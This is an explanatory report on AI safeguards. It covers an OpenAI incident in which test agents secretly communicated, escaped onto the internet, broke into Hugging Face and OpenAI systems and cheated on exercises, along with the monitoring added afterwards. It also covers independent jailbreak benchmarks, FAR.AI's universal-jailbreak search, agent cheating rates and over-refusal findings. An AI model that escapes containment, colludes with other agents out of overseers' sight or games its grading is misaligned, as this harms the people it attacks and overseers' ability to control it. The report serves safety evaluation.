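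Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another. They escaped onto the internet, searched for information that would help them pass, and broke into Hugging Face's servers and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. METR counted about 1,200 agents that communicated and about 700 that joined the attack. Some of the others recognised that the attack was wrong and declined to take part.

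The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the grading software would also check how they had found it. The attack did not improve their scores.

All three kinds of failure occurred here:

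- OpenAI had left out the safety classifiers and other protections that it uses for customers. In later tests, ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems on these exercises.
- It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, but did not run them on these tests. The company says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, so this may overstate how well it would have handled an unfamiliar attack.
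- An internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. The people who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the affected system and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were communicating again.

OpenAI discovered the agents' activity through an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from tests. OpenAI has admitted many of the facts about the July break-in, but the court must decide whether the company broke the law.

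The three basic practices mostly address cases where a user asks a released model for something harmful. Here no user made such a request, the main model was never intended for release, and the harm came from its actions rather than an answer, so a better filter on ChatGPT would have made no difference.

### What OpenAI added

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, extends defence in depth to the whole life of a model, from research to use by employees to public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

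During research, OpenAI now trains models in isolated systems without live internet access. It tests the isolation by having teams of its own models try to escape. It monitors everything its frontier research models do, and if one reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. Before employees can use a model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. At public release, OpenAI still applies the older tests and misuse protections, and it also reviews alerts from employees' use.

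One part of this monitoring, which checks a model's output token by token, adds about 20% to the computation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The new system has already dealt with at least one real case. In September 2026, the monitors detected a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The isolation had failed again, but this time OpenAI responded to the alarm by stopping training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it fixed the fault.

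OpenAI also says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor gives the instruction, so they don't include the time it takes to detect a problem. In July, the agents had been back in contact with one another for 11 days before the alert exposed them.

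## Independent tests of whole systems in 2026

Developers produce most of the published figures on their own safeguards, and each developer chooses its own tests. They usually compare a new model with their previous one, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out. These comparisons can show progress, but a buyer or regulator can't use them to judge whose safeguards are stronger. GovAI found no agreed way to compare developers' safeguards against biological misuse. In the second half of 2026, three outside organisations each published results from running the same tests on several companies' systems.

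### Too few shared tests

*HELM Safety*, an early attempt at a common test, came from Stanford University in November 2024. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran 24 language models through five public tests: BBQ, which has 58,492 questions about social bias; SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 blunt harmful requests; HarmBench, which measures resistance to jailbreaks; XSTest; and the 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected at Anthropic.

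The researchers also counted the results that were already public. Running five tests on 24 models would produce 120 results, but developers and the tests' creators had published only 17 for the current versions. Sixteen of the models had none. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but only 12 had been used on leading models by March 2024.

Fixed public tests also go out of date. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a database entry covering 81 models, now marks that test as saturated, which generally means scores are too high to separate the best models. The same database also marks Röttger and colleagues' XSTest as saturated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models still rarely publish results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that transparency declined in 2025.

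A common test also has to specify which version of a system it measures. Bowen and colleagues, at the non-profit FAR.AI, want developers to report results both with and without safeguards, and to give approved government bodies the details that are too dangerous to publish. Google's results for Gemini 1.5, for example, covered only the model with safeguards. However, Google's cloud service at the time let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data, which could remove its refusals. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no detailed results of either kind.

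A model's grade can depend on whether it is tested with an output filter. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, two Mistral models received a "Fair" rating on their own and a "Good" rating with a filter.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four systems

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reported FAR.AI's attacks on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. FAR.AI attacked each model through its company's own service, so the attacks had to get past any filters the company ran there.

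The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests made their harmful purpose clear. The other half asked for technical details with little legitimate use, so they would be harmful even without a stated purpose. Outside experts reviewed the second half and sometimes disagreed about the chemistry and explosives requests, where harmful and ordinary uses overlap more.

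FAR.AI then assembled jailbreaks from 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. These techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each one went through three rounds:

1. It had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain.
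2. It had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests in that domain.
3. It had to succeed on at least 75% of all 72 requests, which means at least 54.

A combination that passed all three rounds in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

| System | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
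| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert red-teamer's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini, although the red-teamer had not tailored them to either system. The expert's combinations mostly exploited the same weak domains that the random search had found.

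Tests with only plainly worded requests would have missed most of this. When FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests ten times with no jailbreak, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one request at least once, so they look equally safe by that measure. Claude answered none, and Grok answered 15.

Newer models were not always harder to jailbreak. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

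The dollar figures are more useful for ranking the systems than for estimating what an attack would cost. They cover the cost of sending requests to the model and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They also depend on how they are calculated. The average divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. A second method estimates the cost for an attacker who screens combinations cheaply, checks the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first that works. It also adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are less useful to an attacker than ten different tricks. By this method, a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks costs $206 on Grok and $581 on Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement gives $24 for Grok, which probably comes from the simpler average. When Timm and colleagues varied the second method's assumptions, Grok was always the cheapest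 to break, followed by Gemini.

### What zero successes can rule out

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations doesn't mean that none exists. Let p be the share of all combinations that would work. The chance that n random combinations all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For n = 1,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the test rules out a true rate above about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The upper limit is approximately 3/n. If the 1,000 combinations fairly represent the 100 million possible ones, as many as 300,000 could still work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

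The figure of over $14,000 comes from the same reasoning. Where the search found no successes, FAR.AI's formula assumes about three and calculates what each would cost. The result is identical for Claude and GPT, so it can't show which is stronger.

The expert-guided search is more persuasive evidence. No similar formula applies to it, because the red-teamer chose the combinations deliberately, but 385 of the same 500 combinations worked on Grok. Neither search covers attacks that adapt to a system's responses. FAR.AI left these out because they cost much more to run, though they can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems. The UK AI Security Institute, whose experts adapt their attacks, had found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its trends report.

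Grading errors affect the count too. FAR.AI used a language model to grade answers and compared its grades with human labels on 600 attempts. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

The grader missed 33% of successes in biology, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% on average, below the threshold for counting as universal. The actual effect is probably smaller, because graders tend to miss borderline answers more often than clear ones, and ten biology jailbreaks did reach the threshold on Grok 4.3. Still, the missed successes are a reason to be cautious about the finding that random search produced no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four systems.

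The grader's miss rate for the two strongest companies is unknown because human reviewers found no successes in the random attempts they read, 100 on an earlier Claude model and 100 on GPT-5.5. This supports the conclusion that successes against these companies' models are rare, although by the same calculation, 100 attempts rule out only success rates above about 3%.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI used the same set of attacks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A system meets version 1.0 if no known or easily found example of these jailbreaks can reliably get working help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI describes the standard as a minimum. A system that passes may still be insecure, but one that fails lacks protection that competitors already provide.

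The standard sets out what a system must withstand and leaves the method to the developer. As ways to reach it, Timm and colleagues recommend five measures:

- monitoring the model's reasoning, where signs of harmful help may appear before the answer does
- using activation probes, which can be harder to bypass than filters that read only text
- running separate input and output filters that recognise common disguises and take the whole conversation into account
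- training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's
- testing combinations of attacks as well as single ones.

Developers have publicly described all of the necessary defences, and more than one company already uses them, so the standard is realistic. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. But the standard is based on current practice, so if the leading companies' defences are not good enough for the next generation of models, the standard won't be either, unless FAR.AI raises it.

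Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is plausible, but the four systems differ in more than their filters, and the researchers did not switch off any layer to measure its contribution.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched an index on 1 December 2026 that, unlike FAR.AI's test, gives systems credit for answering harmless questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines five tests. Four are versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench (an over-refusal test). The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and checks whether common attack techniques can overcome refusals.

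The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. Refusals count for more because the index covers only severe harms that nearly everyone condemns, including weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and child abuse.

The weight given to refusing harmful requests can decide how models rank. Suppose one model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% and answers 95%. In a simple weighted average, the second model scores higher unless refusals make up more than about 76% of the score. A model that refuses everything is useless, but it would still score 60 out of 100 if refusals counted for 60%.

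The first version of the index leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgment or context. It also postpones tests for sycophancy and sexual images made without consent, so it would not have measured the failures of GPT-4o in April 2025 or of Grok in January 2026. Artificial Analysis chose the harms with the help of industry partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft, which develop models themselves. Their advice probably made the index more relevant to business customers, but it also gives them some influence over a test that may rank their products.

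### Blocked by the service or refused by the model

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. Its launch article distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the service, in which a filter rejects the request before the model writes anything. Both count as refusals, but the model and the filter fail in different circumstances.

Companies differed considerably in how many of FAR.AI's plainly worded requests they blocked before the model ran. The table gives the share each service blocked, averaged over the two kinds of request.

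| System | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 82% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 90% | 11% | 8% | 88% |

Anthropic's service blocked every request, so this test did not measure how Claude itself would have responded. Nearly all the chemical weapons requests to GPT-5.6 Sol got past the first check, but it answered none of them, so its training or a later filter must have prevented it from answering.

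Google and xAI blocked most requests about biology but few or none about explosives and cyberattacks. Biology was the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak for either company's system. This is some evidence that the filters helped, though the grader's high miss rate in biology could explain part of this result. Blocking some plain requests was not enough by itself. Grok's service blocked 39% of those about chemical weapons, but chemistry was still its cheapest domain to break under FAR.AI's second method.

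The distinction also matters when people use a model without the service's filters, as Anthropic's contractors did, because only the model's own refusals are left.

### Gray Swan's newest results

Gray Swan, a security company, collects attacks through public competitions to break models. It has held 19 competitions since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses these attacks in private tests, which developers can't train on. Gray Swan has tested 54 models on chemical and biological weapons and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards.

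The last column below shows the estimated number of attempts an attacker would need for an even chance of at least one success, if each attempt were independent.

| System, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological | Attempts for an even chance (chemical, biological) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 50, 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 30, 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 12, 11 |

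Real attempts are not independent, because some attacks work repeatedly and others never do. But at these rates, a persistent attacker can still get an occasional harmful answer. This is consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, because a single break is much easier to achieve than one method that works on three-quarters of the requests in a domain.

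Attacking skill was unevenly spread in the competition that Gray Swan held from 16 to 27 November. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. Success rates by model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gray Swan also tests how models behave as agents, including how often they cheat on ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking them. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst as agents.

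### Why the rankings can differ

The three organisations measure related but different things.

| | FAR.AI | Artificial Analysis | Gray Swan, chemical and biological tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Random search, and one expert; no adjustment to a system's responses | Plain requests, and common attack techniques | Attacks drawn from public competitions |
| Harms | CBRN weapons, explosives, cyberattacks | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm, child abuse and others | Chemical and biological weapons |
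| Main result | Number and cost of universal jailbreaks | Weighted average of refusals and harmless answers | Chance of a break per attempt |
| Open-weight models | None tested | Run without separate filters | Among the models tracked |

A company's ranking can change with the risks and models tested, even if its product stays the same. The dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues built from public benchmarks gave xAI's models a better average score than Google's, but FAR.AI, using random search, found more than three times as many universal jailbreaks in Grok as in Gemini. Both results could be right, because the dashboard covered a wider range of risks and several models from some companies. Averages can also hide a serious weakness. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, described in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, combines six tests of high-risk behaviour into one number, so a model that does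 very badly on one test could still rank well.

Grading errors distort these measures differently. FAR.AI's 75% mark protects its measure against occasional false positives but makes missed successes important. Gray Swan's low rates are much more sensitive to false positives. FAR.AI's grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as breaks. A grader with that error rate would give a 2.3% break rate for a system that never broke, which is higher than Gray Swan's chemical result for GPT-6.2 Astra. Rates this low are meaningful only if the grader makes far fewer such errors.

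Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without filters because a motivated attacker would run them that way. This is the right test of what an attacker can get, but it understates the protection in a product that a careful company builds on the same model with its own filters. The Mistral models' grades improved when MLCommons added a filter, which shows that the difference can be large enough to matter.

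SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its refusal test vary from day to day, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers are altering the models' safeguards. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June and the other three systems in the week of 13 July. FAR.AI's ranking may therefore be out of date by the time a buyer reads it, even if the models' names haven't changed.

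### Refusals and harm prevented

A refusal rate measures how often a system declines requests, but the effect on real-world harm depends on several other things, including whether the system declines the right ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of model and supporting software on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. A system with a high refusal rate can therefore also block harmless research.

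Timm and colleagues checked that the answers were specific and relevant, but did not measure whether they were accurate or how much they would have added to an attacker's abilities. Earlier research found that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but more recent work suggests that this effect disappears in more capable models, so developers can't rely on it.

People who are refused can also go to another system. Suppose 1,000 people ask one system for help with an attack, and it refuses 990 of them. If 900 of those get the same help from a competitor, the refusals have stopped only 90 people from getting it. Raising the refusal rate from 99% to 99.9% would stop about one more person, while fixing the competitor's system could stop hundreds. FAR.AI therefore argues that security depends heavily on the weakest frontier system an attacker can access, and an attacker who can run a capable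 open-weight model may not need a hosted system.

The calculation leaves out some benefits of refusing. Each further system an attacker has to try takes time and gives someone another chance to notice, and some people give up. Others never ask because they expect a refusal, and testing a model can't show how many there are.
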